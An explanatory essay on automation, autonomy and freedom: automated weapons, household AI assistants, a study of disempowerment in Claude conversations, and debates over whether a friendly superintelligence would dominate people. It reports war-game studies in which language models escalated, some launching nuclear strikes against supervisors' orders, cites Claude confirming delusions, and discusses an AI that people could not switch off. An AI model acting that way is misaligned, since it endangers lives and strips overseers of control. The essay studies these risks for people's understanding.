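When missiles get faster, ships need guns that fire without waiting for human approval. Attackers then send more missiles at once, and the defenders need still faster guns. Each step is sensible for the navy that takes it, and a navy that kept human approval would lose ships. This is the two-firm example with lives at stake, and it comes closer to the drift argument than Robodebt did, because people hand over the decision to get a better result. But the pressure applies mainly to decisions that must be made within seconds, so it does not explain why anyone would need to choose bombing targets in Gaza at 20 seconds each.

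Automated weapons on both sides might also start a fight that neither government wanted. A drone could mistake a patrol for an attack and fire, and the other side's weapons could return fire before anyone had called the capital. Exchanges could cancel trades after the flash crash, but sinking a ship cannot be undone. In September 1983, Soviet computers indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles. His case does not show that people are always the safer choice, since a more frightened officer might have believed the computers.

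In an experiment by Rivera and colleagues, described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), five language models played national leaders in simulated crises and could negotiate, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks, though peaceful actions were more common. In a later study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, some disobeyed their supervisors' orders by launching nuclear strikes, and models with better reasoning were no safer. These were games with invented consequences, and much newer models have since appeared. The results are a good reason to keep language models away from decisions about starting a war, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a real system would escalate.

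Countries have sometimes escaped such races by agreement. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. They point out that no comparable test exists for AI. A drone that waits for approval may differ from one that does not by a few lines of code, which its owner could change the day after an inspection. Each country would have to trust its rival to keep people in control during a war the rival might be losing.

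Other limits would be easier to check. Inspectors can count launchers and measure how far and how long a drone can fly. A drone that can fly for only 20 minutes can't search a town for ten hours, whatever software it runs. States could also agree to keep automated weapons away from a disputed border, where satellites and patrols would notice many of the larger ones. Such rules would give people more time to think before the shooting started, though they would not guarantee good judgment.

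## Personal autonomy and the automation of household life

A family choosing dinner has far more time to decide than a ship's crew facing a missile, and a bad choice does little harm. The family can also cancel most household services at any time. Critics of home automation therefore worry less about sudden disaster than about *personal autonomy*, which means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons.

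Suppose Hannah, a nurse with a husband and two children, has an AI assistant that plans the family's meals, orders their food and clothes, fills in her calendar and answers most of her messages. She can overrule it but seldom does. She is less tired than before, and the children eat more vegetables. Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires, so they would disagree about whether Hannah is running her own life.

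### More work for mother

Earlier household machines were also supposed to free people's time. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the American historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan found that they gave housewives much less free time than one would expect. Many of the machines saved work that other people had done. The cast-iron stove burned less wood than an open hearth, so men had less to chop, but women went from cooking one-pot meals to cooking several dishes at once. Washing machines replaced laundresses and commercial laundries, and so brought the washing back into the home.

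Standards of cleanliness rose too, and families changed their clothes and sheets more often once washing was easier. Suppose a weekly wash takes four hours by hand and one hour by machine. If the family starts doing four washes a week, the machine saves no time, though everyone has cleaner clothes.

Cowan accepted that, with the machines' help, one woman could keep her family as clean and comfortable as a household with several servants had been a century earlier. Families had also rejected more efficient arrangements, such as communal kitchens, because they preferred privacy and control over their own homes. Later figures are more favourable to the machines. American women's housework fell by roughly 40 per cent between 1965 and 1995, although smaller families, paid jobs and more help from men also contributed.

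Hannah's assistant could raise standards in a similar way. If it answers every message within seconds, people may send her more messages and take offence when she is slow to reply. Who set it up may also matter. If her husband did, and it gives her all the school runs, it may save him time by taking up more of hers.

### Machines that decide before they can clean

Most home robots still do one physical job, such as vacuuming a floor or mowing a lawn. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid household robot, and planned the first deliveries for 2026. With the owner's permission, an employee would remotely guide Neo through chores it could not do by itself. Software assistants are more advanced. Amazon's Alexa+, launched in 2025, can order groceries and book a table at a restaurant. Someone may therefore have an assistant that decides what to cook and still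 have to wash the dishes.

Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* distinguishes between tools that *augment* people's abilities, *configure* their choices, *simulate* their judgment or *replace* it. In Hannah's kitchen, a set of scales augments her abilities, and a supermarket website configures her choices by listing some products first. A program that suggests a week's meals simulates her judgment, and one that also orders the ingredients replaces it. The essay treats replacement as the greatest threat to autonomy, because people learn to deliberate by deliberating and seeing the results. It allows that some autonomy survives when people set the rules and review the difficult cases. Hannah sets the rules if she chooses the budget, forbids pork and keeps Sundays free.

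### Desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. On Frankfurt's account, she is free when the desire that moves her to act is the one she wants to be moved by. Gerald Dworkin similarly described autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them, without manipulation by others. In one of his examples, Odysseus still governs himself while tied to the mast, because he had his crew tie him there so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

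Hannah may use her assistant to hold herself to her own decisions, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. If she wants to eat well and it keeps crisps out of the weekly order, it is carrying out her considered judgment against her appetite. The same is true if she asked it to keep her Sundays free. But if she wants to spend less and finds each month that she has approved a dozen purchases she can't defend, the assistant is undermining that goal. She might also be happy for it to answer the plumber's messages but ashamed that it answers her sister's.

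These accounts are harder to apply if the assistant has shaped the judgment with which Hannah approves of it. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) predict a state they call *preference inversion*, in which people come to experience their dependence as a preference rather than a lack. Their paper is theoretical and has no new data. An ordinary preference is also easy to mistake for an inverted one, since many people have always hated planning meals. Hannah could try a month without the assistant and then decide whether she wants it back. She shouldn't decide in the first week, which would probably be miserable simply because she is out of practice.

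### Options worth having

The philosopher Joseph Raz held that autonomy requires more than approving of one's life. A person also needs to understand the reasons for her choices, have an adequate range of valuable options, and be free from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food, whose only decisions are trivial, such as whether to eat now or later and which ear to scratch. He also imagined a woman on an island where a fierce animal constantly hunts her, so everything she does is about survival. In his view, neither of them has the options that autonomy requires.

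Choosing between five brands of pasta gives Hannah little more autonomy than choosing which ear to scratch. If the assistant offers her that choice but fills every evening so that she never considers joining a choir, she has lost an option worth having. The assistant could also free an evening for her by taking over the shopping. A parent with two jobs and no help may live a little like the hunted woman, so on Raz's account the people with the least time may gain the most autonomy from an assistant.

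Other philosophers, many of them feminists, defend *relational* accounts, on which autonomy depends on a person's relationships. People learn to judge for themselves with the help of parents, teachers and friends, and a disabled woman may direct her own life because she has a good carer. Depending on others can therefore support a person's autonomy, especially if they listen and take the person's objections seriously. An assistant that asked Hannah what sort of week she wanted, and helped her decide, might support her autonomy in a similar way.

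But some relational accounts of autonomy give more reason to worry about the assistant. Marina Oshana argues that people who live under someone else's authority lack autonomy even if they are content with it. On this view, Hannah's autonomy depends on how much power the assistant's owner has over her, and not only on whether she likes the meals. That power also raises the separate question of domination.

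### Saving thought for what matters

*Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* (Danaher, 2018) examined the objections that AI assistants weaken people's thinking, reduce their autonomy and damage their relationships. The paper began with a remark by the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, who compared thoughts to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments. If mental effort is limited in this way, an assistant that handles trivial matters should leave more of it for important ones.

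Nicholas Carr, a critic of automation, replies that people who think less get worse at thinking, so they are less able to do it at decisive moments. In one experiment he cites, participants worked on a puzzle about getting people across a river. Those with on-screen help solved it faster at first, but those without help later made fewer wrong moves and remembered the solution better after eight months.

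Danaher accepts that people will probably get worse at tasks they hand over, but he does not think this is always bad. His bank began sorting his spending and suggesting a budget, a job he found mind-numbing and had repeatedly failed at. He stopped tracking his spending in his head and saved more money. To make the loss of such skills a general objection, Carr would have to show that the decline spreads to other kinds of thinking or destroys an ability that is especially valuable in itself. Carr argues that the internet has already made people too distracted for deep thought, and that assistants will make this worse. Danaher replies that this is a reason to use assistants carefully, not to give them up. He also cites research suggesting that being short of money or time uses up mental capacity, some of which an assistant could free.

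He advises against using an assistant when the task is valuable in itself, the decline is likely to be widespread and the practical benefit is slight. This is sensible, but it is easier to apply to a single task than to several together. Hannah might reasonably decide that planning meals, comparing prices and arranging appointments are each unimportant, but if she hands over all of them, she may lose the habit of deciding what her family needs. Similarly, each appliance in Bettelheim's institution seemed harmless when he considered it alone.

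### Who arranges the choices

An assistant can weaken the connection between what a person chooses and what happens. Danaher imagines telling his partner that he has done the vacuuming when a robot did it. He can take credit for buying the robot, but not for the clean floor. This seems a small loss unless someone gets a sense of achievement from housework.

Danaher gives more weight to the worry that assistants manipulate people's choices. Krakauer compares people who follow recommendations to the sailors in the *Odyssey* who eat the lotus and no longer want to go home. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov writes of "invisible barbed wire" that confines people who believe they can go anywhere.

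Danaher tests these fears against Raz's conditions. Hannah may not know why the assistant chose lentils, but she can understand why she let it choose. He sees a serious problem only if she defers so automatically that she no longer reflects. An assistant can also help people sort through their options, because nobody can compare every film or book on sale. Manipulation is harder to dismiss. A canteen can *nudge* its customers by putting fruit at eye level. Software can learn what influences a particular person and keep rearranging her choices accordingly, which the legal scholar Karen Yeung calls *hypernudging*.

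Danaher replies that nobody's preferences are entirely their own, and that the Church once controlled ordinary people's choices in Europe far more tightly than technology companies do now. Personalisation often gives users what they already want. It is also easier to find out who is responsible for abuse when a few well-known companies control the technology. He thinks hypernudging differs from ordinary nudging only in degree.

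A difference in degree can still matter. Suppose manufacturers pay for placement, and as a result the assistant picks a product that costs £2 more in four of its 200 suggestions each week. Hannah would lose £8 a week, or £416 a year. She has left comparing prices to the assistant, so she probably wouldn't notice.

Danaher advises people to consider whether they face too many options to manage alone and whether they object to the motives or power of the company behind the assistant. He accepts that individuals can't deal with hypernudging by themselves and that laws will be needed. But he warns against talking as if people were helpless, since nobody has to use an assistant. That is a fair point while people can live normally without one, but it would be less convincing if schools and doctors arranged everything through assistants and stopped answering the phone.

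### Affection by app

The philosopher Evan Selinger objects that apps that send affectionate messages on the user's behalf are deceptive. One of them, BroApp, which may have been a joke, was supposed to text a man's girlfriend so that he could spend more time with his friends. Danaher finds deception unconvincing as a general objection, because someone could write three sincere messages on Monday and have a program send them during the week.

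Selinger also argues that some messages matter because the sender is thinking of the other person at that moment. Danaher considers this a much better objection, but it applies only to some messages. A text saying that Hannah has arrived safely is useful whoever sends it, but if her husband writes that he loves her, an automatic reply doesn't show that she is thinking of him.

People also reply to "I love you" without thinking, and Danaher asks why an app's automatic reply should be worse than a person's. Perhaps both are bad, perhaps people are more in control of their own habits than of a company's software, or perhaps they trust what is familiar. The two also differ in practice, because even if Hannah answers her sister from habit, she has at least heard what her sister said. If the assistant answers, Hannah may never find out that her sister is unhappy.

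People often write messages together with an assistant. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose the word "midtended" for creative processes that fall between what a person intends and directs from within and what outside resources contribute. If the assistant drafts Hannah's apology to her sister and Hannah changes half of it, the result is partly hers, but her sister may still care which half she wrote.

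### Otto's notebook

These objections treat the assistant as something outside the person. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) argues that a tool can be part of someone's thinking. One of its examples is the computer game *Tetris*, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player takes about a second to rotate a shape in her head, but about 0.3 seconds to choose and use a button that rotates it on the screen. Players use the button partly to work out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argued that we would call this thinking if a brain implant did the same job, and they saw no good reason to treat the button differently.

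Clark and Chalmers applied the same reasoning to memory. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and keeps a notebook of everything he needs to remember. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. They concluded that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

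On this view, Hannah may have extended her thinking into the assistant without giving any of it up. Clark later argued in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that it is human nature to build thinking systems partly out of tools, and that this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. This is a good reply to the assumption that only unaided thinking is really one's own. It also makes dependence look more serious, since taking the assistant away from Hannah would then be more like injuring her than confiscating a gadget.

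But the argument fits a notebook better than an assistant. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts it automatically. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this last condition was essential. A shopping list that Hannah dictated meets all four conditions, but a meal plan that the assistant made up this morning doesn't meet the last. Automatic trust is also risky when a system produces new advice. The students in Skitka's experiment followed a computer's instructions even when they were wrong.

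Companies routinely change their assistants, whereas the maker of Otto's notebook does not keep rewriting it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. After many users complained, it restored the model for paying customers within days. Clark and Chalmers imagined a twin of Otto who had written down 51st Street by mistake and therefore believed that the museum was there. If a company could change the entry overnight, it could change Otto's belief without giving him a reason to change his mind.

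Clark and Chalmers pointed out that brains are unreliable too, since people sleep, get drunk and become emotional, but nobody earns money by deciding when a person falls asleep. Margondai and colleagues add that many AI products are designed to keep people using them, and that an assistant that remembers its users learns about them while they get less practice at judging for themselves. They accept that the point about learning does not apply to systems that retain nothing about their users.

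The extended-mind argument therefore strengthens the case for protecting users. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* examines what the argument implies for a right to mental integrity. If Hannah's assistant is part of her mind, a company that secretly alters it might be violating that right rather than only changing a product. Even someone who rejects the argument could want the company to tell Hannah about changes and let her take her records elsewhere.

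### What people ask of Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, from one week in December 2025, for signs that AI was undermining people's judgment. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions do not fit her values.

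One example is someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into putting economic needs first against her own values. It might also write a public comment for her that misstates her position.

Transcripts seldom show what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". They also looked for signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user's regret.

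| Kind of disempowerment | What counts as severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes something up | 48 in 100,000 |
| Borrowed value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | none detected |
| Actions that don't fit the user's values | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 18 in 100,000 |

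Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common kind, at 76 in 100,000 conversations. The other two kinds each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent on software development. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and say when to send them, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Others asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. Some people who sent messages Claude had drafted regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me".

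Hannah's use of her assistant might not count as severe, since ordering pasta involves few of her values, though her messages to her sister involve more.

### How far to trust the figures

The data come from one company's product, and other assistants have different users and habits. Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation separately, so they usually could not tell what people did afterwards. Someone who later regretted taking Claude's advice may never have told Claude, so the researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

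The ratings may also be wrong in the other direction. More than 95 per cent were within one step of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale. A program that rated everything "mild" would be within one step of every human rating except "severe". Severe cases are so rare that even a low error rate can greatly inflate their count. If the system wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe for false beliefs, those mistakes alone would account for about two thirds of the 76 in 100,000.

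Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were lower than average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, often by saying they regretted it.

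Users rated whole conversations and never saw alternative answers, so their approval does not prove that they preferred the disempowering ones. Their approval may also reflect a lasting human wish to let someone else decide. But it is still a problem for Danaher's advice that people judge for themselves whether an assistant is doing them good. He is probably right that people know best whether they are happy, but they are less reliable judges of whether what they have come to believe is true.

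Moderate and severe potential became more common in these rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not say why. Possible causes include new models and changes in who gave ratings or in how willing people were to confide in Claude.

### Deferring without losing control

Sharma and colleagues do not consider deference disempowering in itself. Children defer to their parents, and some adults choose to let another person lead. A patient who follows her doctor's advice takes a risk, because the doctor controls her prescription and much of what she knows about her illness. But if the advice is accurate and serves what she cares about, following it does not disempower her.

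They say much the same about lost skills, such as navigating by the stars. Losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needs it to see her situation accurately, sense what matters to her or act on her values. By this standard, Hannah can safely forget how to plan a week's meals, but it would be worse if she forgot how to work out what she wants to say to her sister.

This seems right as an account of whether a particular conversation has disempowered someone. But Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to people, while the drift argument is about whether people could take their decisions back. Hannah could have ten years of conversations that Sharma and colleagues would rate as harmless, and then find that she couldn't manage without the assistant when its maker doubled the price.

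## Whether a benevolent machine ruler would make people unfree

Suppose the company that makes Hannah's assistant never doubles the price or swaps her usual pasta for an advertiser's, and she is happy with the assistant for thirty years. Some philosophers would say the company has not reduced her freedom, since it has not stopped her from doing anything. Others would say she is less free than she looks, because the company could have done these things at any time and she could not have prevented it. They would disagree in the same way, with far more at stake, about a machine that governed a whole country kindly.

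### The kindly slave-owner

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described one kind of freedom as being able to act without obstruction by other people. On this view, freedom is *non-interference*, and a person loses it only when someone obstructs her.

Suppose a slave's owner is fond of him and lets him work, travel and marry as he likes. Nobody interferes with him, so he is free by the test of non-interference. But he does all of this with his owner's permission, which the owner can withdraw for any reason or none. A prudent slave will watch his owner's moods and laugh at the owner's jokes, even if the owner has never asked him to.

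The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, takes this idea from the Romans, who thought a slave was unfree however much his master let him do. Pettit calls the slave's condition *domination*. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning that nothing forces it to consider the other's interests or opinions. Freedom from domination is called *republican* freedom, after the Roman republic. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, borrows Pettit's image of a doorkeeper, in which a person is free only if the doors are open and nobody could shut them with little difficulty or penalty.

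Interference can also occur without domination. Hamilton uses another of Pettit's examples, in which an alcoholic may thank a friend for locking up the drink. Similarly, a tax takes people's money but need not dominate them if they can challenge it in court and vote out the government that imposed it.

Pettit is mainly concerned with *basic liberties*, the choices that matter most for living well in a particular society, such as where to live, what to say and whom to associate with. An employer who could sack his staff for their political opinions dominates them, even if he lets them say what they like at election time. Pettit thinks people have enough protection when they pass the "eyeball test", meaning they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

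A defender of non-interference can reply that the slave's real problem is the risk that his owner will lose his temper, or die and leave him to a cruel nephew. If the chance of interference were close to zero, the loss of freedom would be too. Pettit answers that being under someone's power is a separate concern from risk, and remains one however unlikely the person is to use that power. The two sides may never agree about a slave who doesn't know he is one and whose owner never interferes. But people usually do know, and they change their behaviour long before anyone uses the power, so counting only actual interference misses much of what slaves, wives and employees have complained about.

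### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that computers might one day get control and that, if people were lucky, they might keep us as pets. Many researchers who take the danger seriously hope to ensure that a *superintelligent* AI, one far more capable than people at nearly everything, would be friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would not be enough. His argument has four premises:

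1. People are free only if nothing dominates them.
2. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, whether or not it wants to.
3. A superintelligent AI would have this power, because people could not stop it.
4. Making the AI friendly would change what it wants to do, but not what it is able to do.

He concludes that even a friendly AI would make people unfree. They would be like a kind owner's pets, which have the run of the house only as long as the owner allows it. Butler thought people would probably be better off this way, but he was thinking about their comfort.

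Sparrow argues that an AI that interfered only for people's own good would still be a dictator, though a benevolent one. An AI might instead ask people what they wanted and carry out their decisions, as a civil service is supposed to. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool for this, but he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason". A government has to give its citizens reasons, and they must be able to restrain it if the reasons don't convince them, in the last resort by overthrowing it. People would not have this power over an AI that listened to them only because it chose to, since they couldn't prevent it from changing its mind.

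Critics of the second premise say that it makes domination far too common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Domination* (2018) describes one stock example, a gentle giant who could overpower his neighbours but never would. Republicans can reply that the police would arrest him if he tried, so he cannot do it at will. That reply would not apply to a superintelligent AI, because nobody could stop it.

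The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Sparrow takes it from the writers he criticises, who generally assume that such an AI could defeat any attempt to limit its power. He admits that he can't tell how likely anyone is to build one. If people could reliably overrule the AI, his argument would not apply to it.

The mere prospect of a superintelligence does not make anyone unfree today because, on Pettit's account, an agent that is able to interfere dominates people only once it exists. But if the third premise is true, people have to decide before they build the AI, because they could not reverse the decision afterwards. Sparrow therefore thinks that anyone who takes the prospect seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

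### Luck's comparison with God

In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), the philosopher Morgan Luck tests this argument by replacing the AI with God. Luck uses Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, from which Swinburne infers that God is also perfectly good. People could not overthrow such a God or meet God as an equal, so God would fail Sparrow's tests as badly as the AI does. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should then hope that God does not exist. Many believers would find that absurd, and so would atheists who wish there were a God.

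Luck therefore doubts that people should want to be free of all domination. He imagines that people grow rich and decadent with the help of a friendly AI, then decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. If the AI can never act against human interests, people destroy or dominate all other sentient life, but if it can, it stops them. Luck thinks it is better that the AI stops them, even though it then dominates humanity. He suggests that people should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while leaving room for someone to interfere when that is right.

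He draws support from another philosopher, Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents cannot raise children without some power to interfere arbitrarily, because removing all of it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

The alien story is a good reason to think that freedom can matter less than other things. Sparrow could accept this, since he allows that people might have reason to become an AI's pets in some circumstances. But the story does not show that the power to stop atrocities has to be beyond anyone's control. A court can stop a man from killing his neighbours, and he can appeal its ruling. Luck could reply that in his story no uncorrupted person is left to hear the appeal. That is true, but it makes the story a poor guide for people who still have decent judges and voters.

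Parents are also less like the AI than they seem. Their power shrinks as their children grow up, and a court can remove children from abusive parents. The AI's power might well grow, with no court able to restrain it.

The comparison with God has a similar weakness. Swinburne's God is good by definition, but people would have to test an AI to find out whether it was good, and it would be much cleverer than they are. Building an AI is also a human decision, unlike God's existence. Someone could consistently hope that there is a God and refuse to build a machine with even a fraction of God's power.

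Luck is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler. He claims only that if the AI interfered only when it should and its rule were still bad, the loss of freedom would not be the reason. His disagreement with Sparrow is smaller than it first appears, because both think a friendly AI would dominate people. They differ on how much people would lose under a master that behaved perfectly.

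### Whether a machine can dominate anyone

Sparrow's AI has desires and makes decisions. Most systems people depend on do not, at least in any ordinary sense. Republicans usually say that only an agent can dominate. A drought that ruins a farmer does not dominate him, because it has no will that he needs to please.

Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably achieve some goal in varying circumstances, guided by how it represents them. Some agents make new plans for situations they have not met. Others have a ready plan for each of a few situations, like a team of lifeguards trained to deal with currents, cramp and rocks. Such a team could dominate swimmers if it had unlimited power to decide who may enter the water. To dominate anyone, an agent also has to know it has the power to interfere.

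Pettit applies these ideas to people and groups, but his definition of an agent does not mention brains. An AI that ran a power grid and worked out new ways to keep it running might qualify as an agent, whether or not it was conscious, while a program that checks whether a claimant earns less than £900 a month would not. Whether AI can dominate people therefore depends on the particular system.

Some philosophers think that domination does not need an agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan hold that laws, norms and customs can dominate people by giving them a lower standing. On this view, a woman in a patriarchal society is dominated even if she avoids every man who might control her. The encyclopedia also mentions warehouses where software sets workloads and cuts the hours of workers who fall behind, and where workers usually cannot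 contest its decisions.

Republicans like Pettit would look for the people who dominate others *through* the software. This seems right in the warehouse, since the owners chose the software and could change it. This approach is harder to apply to the drift argument, where the machines' owners are as helpless as everyone else. If the machines are not agents, then on the strict view nobody dominates these people, although they have as little say as the slave.

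Pettit accepts that people can complain about an injustice that no one in particular committed, because the state may be able to correct it. But in the drift argument, the state has lost control too. A republican who wants to call this outcome unfreedom would do better to side with Gädeke and Hasan, or to blame the governments that let it happen while they could still prevent it.

### Fixed rules and off switches

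An AI might be friendly because its designers had made it unable to want anything else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit thinks that a powerful agent's self-restraint reduces domination only if it disables the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might. A master who has promised never to use the whip still dominates his slaves, while one who cannot lift it has at least lost that power. So an AI that could not act against people's interests might not dominate them.

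Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that something with such limits would be a genuine agent. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, yet they are still agents. Sparrow's better objection is that fixed motives make mistakes permanent. People need protection from arbitrary power, but they also need to be able to change their minds. If designers permanently forbade an AI to ration water because water is plentiful in their time, their grandchildren would be safe from the AI's whims but might die of thirst in a drought.

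Suppose the 10,000 adults in Ines's town vote each year on whether to keep the AI that runs it or switch it off, and the AI cannot influence the vote or resist the result. This meets Sparrow's demand that citizens be able to remove their rulers, and it would be odd to call such an AI the town's master. But the vote would give them little control if they couldn't find out what the AI had done or manage without it.

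Voting also protects majorities better than minorities. If the AI gives better medical care to the 6,000 people on the east side of town than to the 4,000 on the west side, the east side can keep it in office indefinitely. Pettit therefore thinks that individuals and small groups must be able to contest decisions as well as vote. A family on the west side should be able to complain to a court that could order the AI to change.

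An off switch also gives power to whoever holds it. If only the manufacturer could turn off the town's AI, the manufacturer would replace the AI as the townspeople's possible master.

### The company and the state behind the machine

The philosopher Jonne Maas argues in *Making Sense of Digital Domination* (2024) that AI already dominates every citizen of a modern digital society in this sense. People increasingly depend on AI systems in health care, finance, the courts and government for their basic liberties. Someone who is refused treatment, for example, may be too ill to find a job. Maas also argues that nobody can effectively hold these systems to account. That seems too sweeping, since some people can appeal to a tribunal that has the power to help them.

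The paper's abstract describes domination as a relation between a person and the AI itself. But in a doctoral thesis, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, Maas says that a system's developers dominate people, partly because they hold so much of the decision-making power. *Machine learning and power relations* adds the organisations that use the systems, since people who need a system to achieve their goals depend on both its developers and those organisations.

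With present systems, the power usually lies with developers and the organisations that use their products, rather than with the systems themselves. A bank could change its lending model to favour its directors' friends, but the model cannot decide to ruin a customer out of spite. With a public service, it may be hard to say whether the company or the state has the power. If a council can quickly replace its software supplier, voters can hold the council responsible. If it can't, the supplier has power over the council, as the supplier of the hospital's medication system has over the hospital.

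The American philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses, gives another reason to consider the people who run the machine. He thinks people's real objection is to being the inferiors of other people. On his account, nobody can be the inferior of a state or a company, because it makes no sense to rank a person against one, but people can be the inferiors of the officials who act in its name. Presumably the same would apply to an AI and the people who run it. Pettit replies that a slave's main complaint is about his master's power, and that the slave's low rank usually follows from that power. If Pettit is right, an AI with no social rank could still be a master.

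A superintelligence would make it especially important to know who was in control. If its makers could not control it, it would dominate everyone, and if it obeyed them perfectly, they would dominate everyone else, much like the elite Kaczynski feared. Engineers who made such an AI obedient would still have to decide whom it should obey.

### Rules in place of officials

Sparks and Jayaram argue in *Rule by Automation* (2022) that automation can make people freer. Republican theorists value the rule of law because it replaces the will of rulers with general rules. But people have to apply the rules, which leaves them some discretion. A law may let police search anyone they reasonably suspect of a crime. Even if every citizen had an equal say in making that law, anyone an officer stops still depends on what that officer decides is reasonable.

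An automated system that only applied the rules would have no will of its own, and neither moods nor flattery would affect its decisions. Sparks and Jayaram therefore think it would complete what the rule of law began. They exclude advanced AI with something like a will, so their view of systems such as speed cameras is compatible with Sparrow's view of superintelligence.

They accept that software can carry out the will of its designers. A bank's lending program does not protect customers from domination if it serves only the bankers' interests and customers cannot contest its decisions. For a public system, they set three requirements: the people's representatives or their appointees must put it in place, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it must rely only on considerations everyone can accept.

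Suppose Joan loses her job and asks the council for help with her rent. A clerk can give her anything up to £300, and nobody reviews his decisions. He is usually generous but gives less to people he finds rude. Joan spends the interview agreeing with him about football and gets £250.

The council then introduces a published rule, which a computer applies. Anyone with an income below £900 a month gets £200. Joan is £50 worse off, but she knows in advance what she will get, she can show when the computer has made a mistake, and she can be rude without risking the payment. In republican terms she is freer, though poorer. Her neighbour Tom gets nothing, because he earns £920. The clerk would have taken into account that Tom pays for his mother's care. That is a real loss, and someone who cared more about Tom's rent than about Joan's dignity could reasonably prefer the clerk.

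It also matters who wrote the rule. Frank Lovett, a republican political theorist, argues that fixed public rules reduce domination even when a powerful group writes them for its own benefit, because everyone else at least knows what to expect. Pettit requires more, including that citizens have an equal say in making the rules. Robodebt supports Pettit's view, since it applied a consistent rule that many people had no practical way to resist.

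The following year, the council buys a model that uses hundreds of details to predict who is likely to lose their home, and pays £200 to applicants who score above a certain mark. Nobody at the council can explain a score, and the contractor can alter the model whenever it likes. Joan has no clerk to please and may feel freer than she did in his office. But the contractor now has a power like the clerk's over every applicant at once. If it raised the pass mark just enough to exclude 2 per cent of 50,000 applicants, 1,000 people would each lose £200 without knowing why. Like the kindly slave-owner, the contractor dominates the applicants even if it never raises the mark.

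The model has two separate faults: Joan can't check her score, and the contractor can change the model at will. If the council made the contractor freeze the model, she still couldn't predict her score or show that it was wrong. If the contractor published the model but could still alter it, she would see every change but couldn't prevent any. The published rule had neither fault, so the council reduced Joan's freedom by replacing it, even if the model is better at finding people who are about to lose their homes.

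### What republican freedom would require

Joan needs to be able to contest a decision, and an explanation alone will not let her do that. Maas imagines a dictator who explains when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects. They understand him better, but nothing forces him to serve their interests. To contest a decision, Joan needs someone who has a duty to hear her and the authority to reverse it.

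If an official decides the appeal, the outcome again depends on human discretion. Sparks and Jayaram accept this but argue that automating the first decision still reduces people's dependence on officials. They suggest that another automated system might handle the appeal, but this would help little if it applied the same mistaken rule.

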